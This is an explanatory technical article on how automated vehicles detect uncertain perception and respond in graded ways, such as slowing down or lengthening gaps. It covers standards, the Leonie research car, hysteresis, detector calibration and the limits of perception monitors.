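# Graded driving responses to uncertain perception in automated vehicles

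## How an automated vehicle perceives, decides and falls back

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers do part or all of the driving. Software builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, radar and other sensors, and further software uses that picture to steer, accelerate and brake. The picture is always incomplete. Darkness, fog, low sun or an unusual object can make it much worse within seconds, sometimes even though no part of the vehicle has broken. Engineers therefore add perception monitors, which check during the drive whether the picture is good enough to act on. When a monitor detects that it may not be, the vehicle can stop or hand the driving over to a person. It can also make a graded response, in which it keeps driving but slows down, leaves more distance to the car in front or avoids certain manoeuvres, changing its driving more as the uncertainty increases.

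### From sensors to brakes

*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper from eleven carmakers and technology companies, splits the driving task into functions that build on one another. The vehicle must locate itself, perceive the relevant objects nearby, predict what they will do, make a collision-free and lawful plan, and carry out that plan.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk, and a pedestrian in a dark coat is waiting at the kerb 60 metres ahead to cross. At about 14 metres per second, the car will reach her in a little over four seconds. A camera records her shape and colour if her coat contrasts enough with the wall behind it, but a single camera does not measure distance directly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it measures distance well and needs no daylight, though dark cloth reflects less light.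 Radar times the return of radio waves. It measures distance well, as well as speed towards or away from the car, but it resolves outlines poorly, so her echo may merge with that of a parked van.

Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), a position, a size and a speed. Neural networks trained on labelled examples usually identify the objects, and a fusion step merges the results from the different sensors. Many systems also keep a grid of the ground around the vehicle and mark each cell as free, occupied or unknown, which works even when the software cannot classify whatever fills the cell. The software then uses a detailed map and an estimate of the car's own position to place the pedestrian on the pavement beside a crossing.

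Every measurement is noisy, so the software keeps a running estimate for each object and corrects it as new data arrive, usually with some version of the Kalman filter. The filter first uses a motion model to bring the old estimate up to the present. This increases the uncertainty, because the object may have moved in a way the model does not allow for. The filter then combines this prediction with the new measurement, weighting each by one over its variance (the square of the standard deviation, which measures spread). If the motion model puts a pedestrian 2.0 metres from the edge of the car's lane with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, and the lidar puts her at 1.4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lidar gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is about 1.5 metres, and the standard deviation falls to roughly 0.27. This reduction in uncertainty is real only if the sensor's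 errors are as small, and as free of constant bias, as the designers assumed.

Prediction software uses the pedestrian's position, speed and object class, plus the map, to predict several possible futures for the next few seconds, with a probability for each: she waits, she walks across, or she steps out and hesitates. The planner chooses a manoeuvre, such as holding speed or giving way, then generates candidate paths and scores them for safety, legality and comfort. The controller converts the best path into steering and braking commands. The cycle repeats many times a second. The planner gets all its information about the street from perception, so if perception misses the pedestrian, the planner does not account for her.

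Some vehicles combine these stages. In an October 2026 paper for the United Nations group that writes rules on automated driving, Japan described "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan was concerned that people can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators would struggle to find the root cause of an accident. A monitor that checks the object list may also have less to check in such a vehicle.

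### Three ways perception fails

The software may miss the pedestrian. She then has no entry in the object list, no predicted path and no uncertainty estimate, because the filter's standard deviations describe only the objects it is already tracking. Nothing in the list indicates a problem, so the planner holds 50 km/h. A monitor has to infer the possible miss from other evidence, such as poor light or weak contrast in the image. Late detection is a milder form of the same failure. If the software first reports her at 25 metres, the car will reach her in less than two seconds at 50 km/h.

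The software may also detect her but misclassify her, say as a post. Her position and her speed of zero are then correct, but the prediction stage gives a post no chance of stepping into the road. Classifiers choose among the classes in their training data, so unfamiliar input, such as a person hidden behind a large parcel, tends to end up in the wrong class or in a catch-all class for obstacles. The software can also mistake a harmless object for a hazard. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway with nothing in its path.

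The software may instead misplace the pedestrian. When a vehicle measures distance with a pair of cameras, the error grows with the square of the distance, so an error of 20 centimetres at 15 metres becomes more than 3 metres at 60. A much smaller sideways error can matter more, because half a metre may decide whether the planner treats her as waiting on the pavement or already in the road. An error in her estimated speed shifts every path predicted from it.

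### Who is there to take over

How a vehicle can respond to uncertain perception depends first on who is responsible for the driving. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines the six levels that most rules and manufacturers refer to, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation with no limits on where it works). Three groups of levels matter here.

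| | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2) | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once |
| Automated driving system that may call on a person (Level 3) | The system | A person in the vehicle, after a request |
| Automated driving system that needs no person (Levels 4 and 5) | The system | The system |

Driver assistance can steer, control speed, or do both, so a Level 2 car may look to a passenger as if it were driving itself. Under the UN rules, however, such systems support the driver without replacing her, and only an automated driving system may let her disengage from driving. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a lane-keeping camera fails, the feature switches itself off, and the driver must resume steering immediately. Momentary lapses caused by a driver assistance system's design limits are not classed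 as system failures in the taxonomy, because catching them is the driver's job.

At Level 3 the person may look away but must remain ready to drive. When the system reaches a limit, it requests a handover, in which a person in the vehicle takes over the driving, and it continues to drive for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide for the public, gives a snowstorm as an example of when the system might make this request. If nobody responds, the taxonomy does not guarantee that a Level 3 system can bring the car to safety by itself in every case. Some systems can do so when there is a clear hard shoulder, but otherwise the vehicle may stop in its lane.

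Newer rules are stricter. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it requires a Level 3 system to bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes to do so. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). These put a similar duty on features that rely on a person, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. One of the two UN texts, Regulation No. 185, was still in its objection period in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

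A Level 4 or 5 system does not depend on anyone in the vehicle, and its designers may prevent passengers from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. Control-room staff do not necessarily take over either. A British paper of October 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person drives the vehicle, from remote assistance, in which that person supplies information while the system keeps driving. With remote assistance alone, the vehicle must still handle the next few seconds using its own sensors.

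### The operating domain and the stop at the end

Every automated driving system below Level 5 works only within an operating domain, the set of conditions for which its developers designed it. Under the European Commission's guidelines on automated vehicles, manufacturers declare at least the types of road, the geographical area, the limits on weather and night driving, and the speed range. The system must also recognise whether it is inside this domain and operate only there. The car at dusk can tell from a map which road it is on, but fog thickens gradually, and the car may have to judge its density with the same cameras that the fog is impairing. ISO also counts the system's own sensing capability among the conditions that make up the domain. On that reading, even a stationary vehicle can leave its operating domain because its view has shrunk.

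When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which the taxonomy defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The standards body BSI gives two examples in its entry *Minimal risk condition*. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop where it is. The UN rules use the phrase "mitigated risk condition" for much the same thing. A proposal for the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises under the title *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, whether in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The risk is minimal only relative to the alternatives at that moment, since a car stopped in a live lane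 in fog is still a hazard to traffic coming up behind it.

Two international standards cover different reasons why a vehicle might get into this position. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers analyse what could happen if a component failed, set safety goals, and design the system to avoid or control random hardware failures and systematic ones such as software bugs. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no such fault but whose specification is incomplete or whose performance is too limited for the situation. Engineers look for the conditions that expose these limits, change the design or restrict its use, test it against known and unknown scenarios, and keep monitoring it after release. A broken camera cable falls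 under ISO 26262, while a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog falls under ISO 21448. Every part of that camera works as intended, but water droplets scatter the light and reduce contrast, so the camera cannot show the pedestrian from as far away as it would on a clear evening. The camera's limited range is the weakness, and the fog is what ISO calls the triggering condition.

The two documents differ on when a vehicle should fall back. In the taxonomy, the grounds are a system failure or an exit from the operating domain. ISO adds the detection of a performance limit or of potentially hazardous behaviour, so poor perception can justify a fallback even when nothing has failed and the weather is still within the declared limits. Under both definitions, either a person or system takes over the driving or the vehicle goes to its minimal risk condition.

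The same documents contain traces of a middle course. The taxonomy allows a Level 4 system to limit its speed and steering during a fallback (limp-home mode), and it describes a Level 3 car with a failed radar that slows down while it waits for the person to take over. In both cases the slower driving lasts only until the vehicle stops or the person takes over. Wood and colleagues went further, writing that an automated vehicle needs to be able to react to insufficient performance by degradation and to drive on within reduced limits. ISO lists functional restrictions, along with handing over authority, as ways to reduce risk.

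Thin fog over the street at dusk could reduce the camera's contrast while the lidar still works, nothing is broken, and the weather is within the operating domain. If the only people on board are passengers in the back seat, what should the vehicle do between carrying on as normal and stopping?

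## What makes a response graded

In the thin fog, the car on the street at dusk could lower its top speed from 50 to 40 km/h and keep going. This is a graded response only if the lower speed depends on an uncertainty signal, such as the contrast in the camera image. One rule converts the signal into a response strength, which determines how much the car changes an aspect of its driving, such as its top speed, the gap to the car in front or the set of permitted manoeuvres. Another rule determines when normal driving resumes. A car that drives at 40 km/h every night, whatever its cameras can see, is not making a graded response because no signal sets its speed.

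Engineers often call this degradation, a word with two meanings. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026), degradation is a state in which part of a system performs worse but still does its job, as a camera might in fog. Other authors use the word for the deliberate change in driving that follows, such as slowing down.

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) distinguish fail-degraded systems from fail-safe ones. A fail-degraded system still provides its function safely, but below its normal performance, like an engine in limp-home mode. A fail-safe system stops providing the function and moves to a defined safe condition. Neither term strictly covers a car in fog, because both presuppose a fault and a design that has already accounted for every technical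 limitation. The distinction is still useful there, because a graded response continues the trip instead of ending it.

### Leonie, an early worked example

Leonie, a Volkswagen Passat estate built for the Stadtpilot project at the Technische Universität Braunschweig, drove itself on the inner ring road of Braunschweig, Germany, with a safety driver on board. *A Surveillance and Safety System based on Performance Criteria and Functional Degradation* (Reschka, Böhmer and colleagues, 2012) describes how the car monitored itself. Its software condensed many measurements into five performance criteria.

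| Criterion | Main inputs | Effect on the car in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy | Satellite and inertial positioning, lane markings | Spoken warning, then automation off |
| Grip value | Rain, temperature, wheel slip, stability-control activity | Changed the driving |
| Viewing area | Whether each sensor was still sending data | Automation off |
| System operation status | Whether hardware and software modules were responding | Automation off |
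| System reaction time | Total processing time from detecting an event to braking | Automation off |

The design allowed four classes of action. The car could change driving parameters, for instance by slowing down or keeping a longer gap. It could modify a manoeuvre, for instance by making a lane change longer and slower. It could rule out a manoeuvre, as when a failed sensor left the neighbouring lane unobserved. It could also force a safety manoeuvre, such as a stop at the roadside, but this goes beyond a graded response as defined here.

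The paper illustrates the link between criterion and action with a simple rule. Each point lost on the road-adhesion criterion lowers the maximum speed by 0.1 m/s. If *g* is the criterion on a scale from 0 to 100 and *v*₀ is the normal maximum, then

*v*max = *v*₀ − 0.1 × (100 − *g*), in metres per second.

At *g* = 80, the car's speed limit drops by 2 m/s, for example from 50 km/h to about 43 km/h. If the same step held over the whole scale, the car could still drive at 14 km/h when *g* = 0. The step of 0.1 m/s per point is a rule of thumb. The team based such rules on available measurements and on past situations in which continuing normal operation was unsafe, not on a calculation of stopping distance.

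*Safe, Dynamic and Comfortable Longitudinal Control for an Autonomous Vehicle*, a companion paper from the same year by Reschka, Böhmer and colleagues, explains where the points come from. The software recalculated the grip value 100 times a second. It subtracted a fixed amount in every cycle in which the stability control, traction control or anti-lock brakes intervened, so half a second of intervention meant about fifty deductions. It subtracted further points when wheel slip exceeded a threshold. For rain, the software took the lower of the current value and the maximum that the rain reading allowed, so steady rain, unlike interventions and wheel slip, did not keep lowering the value.

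In the first paper, Reschka and colleagues acknowledge that only the grip value influenced how Leonie drove, and that an error in any of the other four criteria switched the automation off. The grip value describes the road surface rather than the quality of perception. The criterion closest to perception, the viewing area, depended on whether the sensors were sending data, which a camera or lidar continues to do in fog. The team planned to add the effect of weather on the sensors later, but as built, Leonie had no graded response to uncertain perception.

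Reschka and colleagues tested the grip value only by accelerating a car from standstill to 14 m/s on three to five centimetres of wet snow. Without the grip value, stability or traction control intervened for about 6.75 seconds. When the grip value limited the accelerator, there was less intervention, and the run was smoother and took only a little longer. The team left the effects on top speed and following gap to later work, so the test provides no evidence for the 0.1 m/s rule.

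The most demanding part of the design is the principle that the car must not carry out an action unless it improves safety. In the paper's example, satellite and inertial positioning fails, and emergency braking could be worse than continuing under control in the same lane until the position returns. Taken literally, the principle requires the car to compare what would happen with and without the action, using the same information it has reason to doubt. Leonie's engineers made this judgment beforehand, in their rules of thumb, rather than having the car make it while driving. The principle is therefore a test of the design, and evidence is needed to show that the design meets it.

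The principle applies to mild actions too. According to the companion paper, a permanently lower speed and longer gap would lead other drivers to overtake Leonie and move into its lane more often. The principle also matters for judging the switch-offs. Turning the automation off could improve safety in Leonie because a trained driver was ready to take the wheel, but with only passengers in the back seat, the same action would leave nobody driving.

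### Steps instead of a slope

Leonie's speed rule is continuous, or nearly so, since each point changes the speed a little. A stepped rule instead gives the car a few distinct states and a condition for moving between them. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal propose a scheme with a single intermediate step in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*. It deals with hazards beyond the range of the car's own sensors, such as a stationary vehicle past a blind curve. Other vehicles or roadside equipment may report such a hazard by radio, but the report may be wrong, so the car uses it only to prepare.

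It has a default state, a cautious state and a fallback state. In the cautious state it accepts a lower maximum speed and makes no sideways manoeuvres unless it needs them to avoid a collision. Any stop or emergency manoeuvre still requires its own sensors to confirm the hazard. The car becomes cautious when the reported hazard lies beyond its detection range but within that range plus the distance it needs to slow down gently. That extra distance is

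*d* = (*v*max² − *v*c²) / 2*a*,

where *v*c is the cautious speed and *a* a comfortable deceleration. Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at 1 m/s² takes about 174 metres. With a detection range of 75 metres, the car would start to slow when the reported hazard was about 249 metres away.

In ten simulated runs of each configuration, the cautious car was 4.5 seconds from a collision at its current speed when its sensors detected the hazard, compared with 3.1 seconds for the ordinary car. It needed average braking of 1.3 m/s², compared with 3.3 m/s² for the ordinary car. When the hazard was 50 metres closer than reported, the cautious car had only partly slowed but still had 3.7 seconds. The scenario had one lane, one stationary obstacle and no traffic behind the car, so it could not test the authors' claim that a false report creates no risk of a rear-end collision because the car brakes gently.

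The cautious state compensates for hazards that working sensors cannot yet detect, which is a different problem from sensors that work badly. The car returns to normal speed when the location of the reported hazard comes within detection range and its sensors find nothing. If fog cut that range from 75 metres in clear weather to 40 but the rule still used 75, the car would find nothing at 75 metres and speed up towards a real obstacle. A stepped response to uncertain perception therefore needs a return rule that uses the current detection range.

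Stepped schemes often have more states, though the extra ones may only add ways to stop. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) orders five modes: nominal, detour, comfort stop, safe stop and emergency stop. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has three: normal driving, a degraded mode with lower speed limits, and an emergency stop. It runs several checks at once and follows the most conservative result. This rule is easy to verify, but two mild warnings have no more effect than one, whereas Leonie's wheel-slip deductions add up.

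Steps let engineers state what the vehicle may do at each one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots in general, argues that a degraded mode needs an explicit limit on what the machine may do, and should not be treated as normal operation with somewhat worse performance. A continuous rule needs such a limit too, but it is harder to test because every value of the signal produces slightly different driving. Its advantage is that a small change in the signal produces only a small change in speed, whereas with steps, a slight drop below a threshold can reduce the speed by 10 km/h.

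Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, criticise a design that seems able only to switch between a normal and a degraded version of the driving software. They want the planner to receive information about lost capabilities. A car with poor sensor coverage to the rear could then avoid lane changes but drive straight on normally, because driving straight does not depend on the lost capability.

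The same signal can also call for a stronger response in some situations than in others. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined AI models that drive from camera images and produce written reasoning. The planned path went too far wrong at the same level of disturbance when passing another vehicle as when responding to a stop signal. Beyond that level, the consequences were mostly mild when passing and often severe at the stop signal. A rule based only on the alarm threshold would slow the car equally in both situations.

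### Comfort tuning, emergency braking and slow stops

Several ordinary behaviours, such as comfort tuning, change the same driving quantities as a graded response. A manufacturer may choose gentle acceleration or a long following gap because passengers like them. In a graded response, the driving changes when the uncertainty signal does. Leonie's accelerator rule both reduced wheel spin and smoothed the ride, and its designers ranked safety above comfort. They never let a low grip value weaken the brakes, because that could have interrupted an emergency stop.

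*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) provides usable dividing lines for braking. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without supervision, with a driver available to take over. The regulation distinguishes the maximum speed that the manufacturer declares for the best conditions from a maximum operational speed, which the system selects according to its current sensor capability and the environment. The operational speed is a graded response written into law, though the definition does not specify how the system must calculate it, so the manufacturer chooses the rule.

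An emergency manoeuvre responds to an imminent collision. The regulation counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and the system continues to drive once the danger has passed. Poor perception may make the car brake late, but the obstacle still triggers the braking. A graded response begins before there is any obstacle to brake for. Nolte and colleagues argue that a vehicle needs both, because adapting its tactical decisions can take seconds, while a critical error may need correcting much faster.

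A slow stop at the roadside is easier to confuse with a graded response because the car may brake just as gently, but the car gives up the trip. Under the regulation, a minimum risk manoeuvre aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and ends at a standstill unless the driver takes over first. After a standstill, the system stays off until someone restarts the engine. Gentle braking can also be ungraded. In *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a research vehicle brakes at a fixed 1 m/s² when an error leaves it unable to plan a safe manoeuvre, whatever the error is.

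### Returning to normal

Suppose the car in the fog limits its speed to 40 km/h instead of 50 whenever a confidence signal is below 0.70. The monitor produces one reading a second: 0.74, 0.69, 0.71, 0.68, 0.72, 0.81, 0.78, 0.83, 0.84, 0.86, 0.85. The limit changes four times between the first reading and the fifth, and the driver behind sees its brake lights come on for no apparent reason.

Hysteresis solves this by using separate thresholds for slowing down and speeding up. If the car slows when the signal falls below 0.70 and speeds up only when the signal rises above 0.80, it slows at the second reading and speeds up at the sixth. Between the thresholds, it keeps its current limit. A minimum hold time might also require the signal to stay above 0.80 for three seconds before the car speeds up. The dip to 0.78 then restarts the three-second count, and the car returns to 50 km/h only at the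 last reading.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, two thresholds guarantee a minimum time between switches. The signal has to cross the whole gap between the thresholds, which takes time if its rate of change is limited. With a gap of 0.10 and a signal that changes by at most 0.05 a second, at least two seconds must pass between switches. But spray from a lorry can halve a camera's confidence between two images, so a car that relies on such a signal also needs a hold time.

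Control engineers have another reason for a hold time, which they call dwell time. Rapid switching between two controllers can make the vehicle unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the vehicle under its trusted, simpler controller for a minimum period before the high-performance controller may resume. Only this return is delayed, because delaying the move to caution would defeat the purpose of the hold time.

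Leonie had the same asymmetry. Its grip value could fall within a hundredth of a second, but it returned to 100 only after ten seconds with no rain, no marked wheel slip and no intervention by the stability systems, and then in a single jump. A road stays wet long after the rain stops, so after ten seconds the car could treat a wet road as dry. On a snow-covered road, cautious acceleration might prevent wheel slip for ten seconds, and the software would then restore full acceleration on the same snow.

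In the second case, the response removes the evidence that triggered it. Slowing down could have a similar effect on a camera because its images blur less at low speed. Confidence would rise, the car would speed up, and confidence would fall again. Setting the thresholds further apart would slow this cycle but might not end it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends restoring the conditions needed for normal operation before resuming it, and limiting repeated automatic attempts at recovery. For the car in fog, that could mean returning to 50 km/h only when the camera can again see far enough for that speed, and staying at 40 km/h for the rest of the street after a second failed attempt.

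## What a perception monitor can and cannot report

A car that returns to 50 km/h only when its camera can see far enough again needs a measure of how far the camera sees. Most monitors instead measure something easier to compute, such as the detector's confidence in the objects it has found or how unusual the image looks, and engineers hope that this tracks the danger closely enough to set the car's speed.

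### Existence, class and position

Perception software can miss an object, misclassify it or get its position or speed wrong. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein call the corresponding uncertainties existential, classification and state uncertainty. Detecting and classifying objects remain harder than estimating their position and speed. Fränzle and Hein write that in poor visibility, detection rates often drop below two-thirds and classification accuracy below 90%.

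For the pedestrian at the kerb, the Kalman filter's standard deviation describes state uncertainty. The detector's confidence score covers uncertainty about an object's class and the chance that a reported object is not there. Neither covers missed detections, which have no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Ordinary detectors also do not estimate the probability that a stretch of road without detections is free of obstacles, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025).

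Their alternative is a network that estimates how densely object centres are likely to lie across the image. Adding up that density over an area *A* gives the expected number of objects there, Λ(*A*), and the probability that the area is empty is

*P*(empty) = e^(−Λ(*A*)).

If the expected number of objects in the strip ahead is 0.05, the probability that the strip is empty is about 95%. At 0.5 expected objects, it is about 61%. These probabilities matched the observed frequencies well on street scenes and other test images. They apply to areas of the image, not metres of road, and they capture ambiguity in the data but not gaps in what the network has learned. A network trained without examples of a person behind a large parcel could still predict a low object density at that spot.

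Whether an object exists matters most when the car plans to move into space that it has classified as empty. Fränzle and Hein use the example of passing an obstacle via the oncoming lane. The car can recognise the need for the manoeuvre by detecting some part of the obstacle, even if it mistakes a tyre for a bin. To establish that the manoeuvre is safe, it must confirm that every relevant cell of the oncoming lane is clear of cars, motorcycles and pedestrians, so a single missed detection can cause a crash.

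### Six signals

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list seven sources of uncertainty in perception based on machine learning. They recommend assessing four of these while the vehicle is operating: the scene, the sensors, the model, and how well current conditions match the training data. Together, six common signals cover these four sources, but no single signal covers them all.

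| Signal | Number or alarm | One object or the scene | What it can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health and blockage | Usually an alarm, though blockage can be a number, such as the share of the lens covered | The part of the scene that the sensor covers | Ruling out manoeuvres that need that view, and speed if the sensor faces forward |
| Estimated visibility | Number, ideally in metres | The scene in one direction | Speed and following distance |
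| Disagreement between sensors | Either | One object or patch of road | Speed and clearance near that spot |
| Disagreement between models | Number (the spread of their outputs) | One object or one planned path | Speed and clearance near that object, or the choice of path |
| Stated confidence | Number | One detected object | Clearance and readiness to brake near that object |
| Distance from the training data | Number, which engineers often turn into an alarm with a threshold | Usually the whole image | General caution, or a decision to end the trip |

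Leonie's check covered only whether each sensor was sending data, so a camera with mud on its lens would have passed. A blockage monitor therefore has to examine the image itself, for example by looking for patches that stay blurred while the car moves.

Estimated visibility comes closest to what a graded response needs, because it is a distance that engineers can convert into a speed. Software can infer visibility from the loss of contrast in distant parts of the image. Tesla's driver assistance also has a visibility monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026), a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, classifies checks on brightness and contrast as monitoring of the operating domain. Such checks can miss failures that happen within the declared limits. For example, a detector may miss a person in a dark coat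 at 40 metres on an evening when road markings are visible at 100.

Comparing sensors can reveal that one of them has missed something. If lidar detects something solid in the lane and the camera's detector finds nothing there, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. It also cannot reveal a person whom both sensors miss, for example because she is behind a parked van.

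To measure disagreement between models, engineers run several networks on the same image and calculate the spread of their outputs. This is harder for object detection because the software must first decide which boxes from different networks refer to the same object. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of a detector from different random starting points and grouped their boxes. In crowded scenes, the grouping merged neighbouring objects, and the resulting estimate of position uncertainty was much less reliable than a single network's own estimate.

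Some monitors measure how far an image, or the network's internal representation of it, is from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of unfamiliar input, a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market. A model can fail on familiar input and handle unfamiliar input correctly, so Dario and colleagues regard unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

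### Calibration: what 90% means

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 200 detections a confidence of 90%, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the detector is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a car that relies on its scores takes more risk than its designers intended.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort detections into bins by confidence, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct detections in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections:

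ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|.

Suppose the same detector also produces 800 detections with a confidence of 10%, of which 80 are correct. Confidence matches accuracy in that bin, so the overall error is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. This looks small, but a quarter of the detections on which the car would act most confidently are wrong. The example is plausible because detectors tend to produce many low-confidence detections.

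Calibration also does not measure what the detector fails to find. Suppose a set of images contains 100 people and a detector makes 40 detections, each with 90% confidence, of which 36 are correct. Its calibration is perfect, but it has missed 64 people. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, a fast detector, had a slightly lower calibration error at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021), but it found only 36% of people at night, compared with 55% in clear weather. The clear and night images came from different datasets, so darkness may not account for the whole drop. DETR, a detector with a different architecture, had a calibration error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, which makes its confidence a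 poor basis for any driving rule.

Engineers can recalibrate a detector by learning a correction from held-out data, so that a score of 90% becomes 75% if that is how often the detector is right. The correction works best under the conditions in which it was learned. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a calibration error of 15.5% for a lidar detector on ordinary data and 22.5% on artificially corrupted data. A standard recalibration method reduced the error to 1.9% on ordinary data, but only to 7.1% on corrupted data. Adjusting the correction for how unfamiliar each object looked reduced the error on corrupted data only slightly further, to 6.9%.

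The team also checked position uncertainty. If the detector gives ranges that should each contain an object's position with 80% probability, about 80% of the true positions should lie within them. This check, too, covers only objects that the detector has found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly concludes from two earlier studies that changed conditions hurt a detector mainly by making it miss objects, and that recalibration can repair the confidence scores while accuracy still falls.

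### Why grading needs a ranking

An alarm only requires the monitor to separate situations in which perception is good enough from those in which it is not. A graded response slows the car more as the monitor's signal gets worse, so the monitor must also rank the inadequate situations correctly, from bad to worse.

Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.1 on a clear evening, 0.2 in light rain, 0.9 in thin fog and 0.8 in dense fog. If 50 km/h is safe on the clear evening and in the rain but not in either fog, an alarm that triggers above 0.5 is right in all four cases. A rule that lowers the speed as the score rises would make the car drive faster in dense fog than in thin fog.

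AUROC, the most common measure of a monitor's quality, does not reveal this mistake. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The monitor in the example scores 1.0 because both fogs rank above both safe situations. AUROC counts all failures equally, however severe they are, so it measures only how well a signal works as an alarm. To test whether the signal can also be used to grade the car's response, engineers would have to compare it with the severity of the outcome, such as the speed at which the car would hit something.

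Danger also depends on what the uncertainty is about. Czarnecki and Salay note that perceiving slight roughness in the road matters only for comfort, while perceiving a large pothole matters for safety. A signal that weights both equally would slow the car when safety doesn't require it. An engineer can correct for this by weighting each object's uncertainty by its distance and its position relative to the planned path, but an undetected object has no uncertainty estimate to weight.

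### The stop sign that five models missed

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined disagreement between models as a sign of weak perception. They ran five detectors on the same camera images as a vehicle approached a stop sign. For each image, they set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. An approach counted as safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the vehicle came within its stopping distance and did not fall below that level afterwards.

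In simulation, the spread often reflected how hard the sign was to see. With a clear view in good weather, the mean passed the 0.75 threshold well before the vehicle reached its stopping distance of about 26 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h), and the spread narrowed as the vehicle came closer. In heavy rain and fog, with a low sun and a tree partly covering the sign, the mean was 0.70 at the stopping distance and then swung above and below the threshold. The spread stayed wide until the vehicle was close to the sign, so a rule based on it would have called for caution.

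The team then had a driver take a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the stopping distance was about 19 metres. Between 39 and 19 metres from the sign, all five models gave scores at or near zero, so the spread was also almost zero. The mean score passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres, too late for a comfortable stop. The study's formula implies that a car travelling at about 30 km/h could still have stopped from there, but a rule that slowed the car when the models disagreed would have kept it at 40 km/h.

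The spread has to be narrow whenever nearly all the models miss an object, not only in this run. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)). At a mean of 0.5 it can reach 0.5, but at a mean of 0.01 it can be no more than about 0.1. The spread is therefore largest when some models find the sign and others do not, and smallest when all find it or all miss it.

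Vassilev and colleagues treat a low spread combined with a low mean as a critical indicator of systemic failure. They can do so because they know a stop sign is present, but a car would get the same reading on a road without one. A map could show the car where to expect signs, but the team chose stop signs partly because temporary ones appear near roadworks and school buses, where a stored map may be out of date.

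Two features of the design may have made unanimous misses more likely. All five models were trained on the same images, so they may share blind spots. Setting scores below 0.20 to zero also removed weak evidence of an object, so four scores of 0.05 and one of 0.19 would have become five zeros. More varied models and sensors should disagree more often, but they could still all miss the hidden sign.

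In a second run, at 10 mph (16 km/h), the mean stayed high from about 28 to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres while the spread widened sharply. The mean recovered before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The wider spread showed that some models had lost a sign they had already found, which is a more useful warning. The study covers one type of object, one camera and only these two runs on a real road, so it shows that a unanimous miss can happen but not how often.

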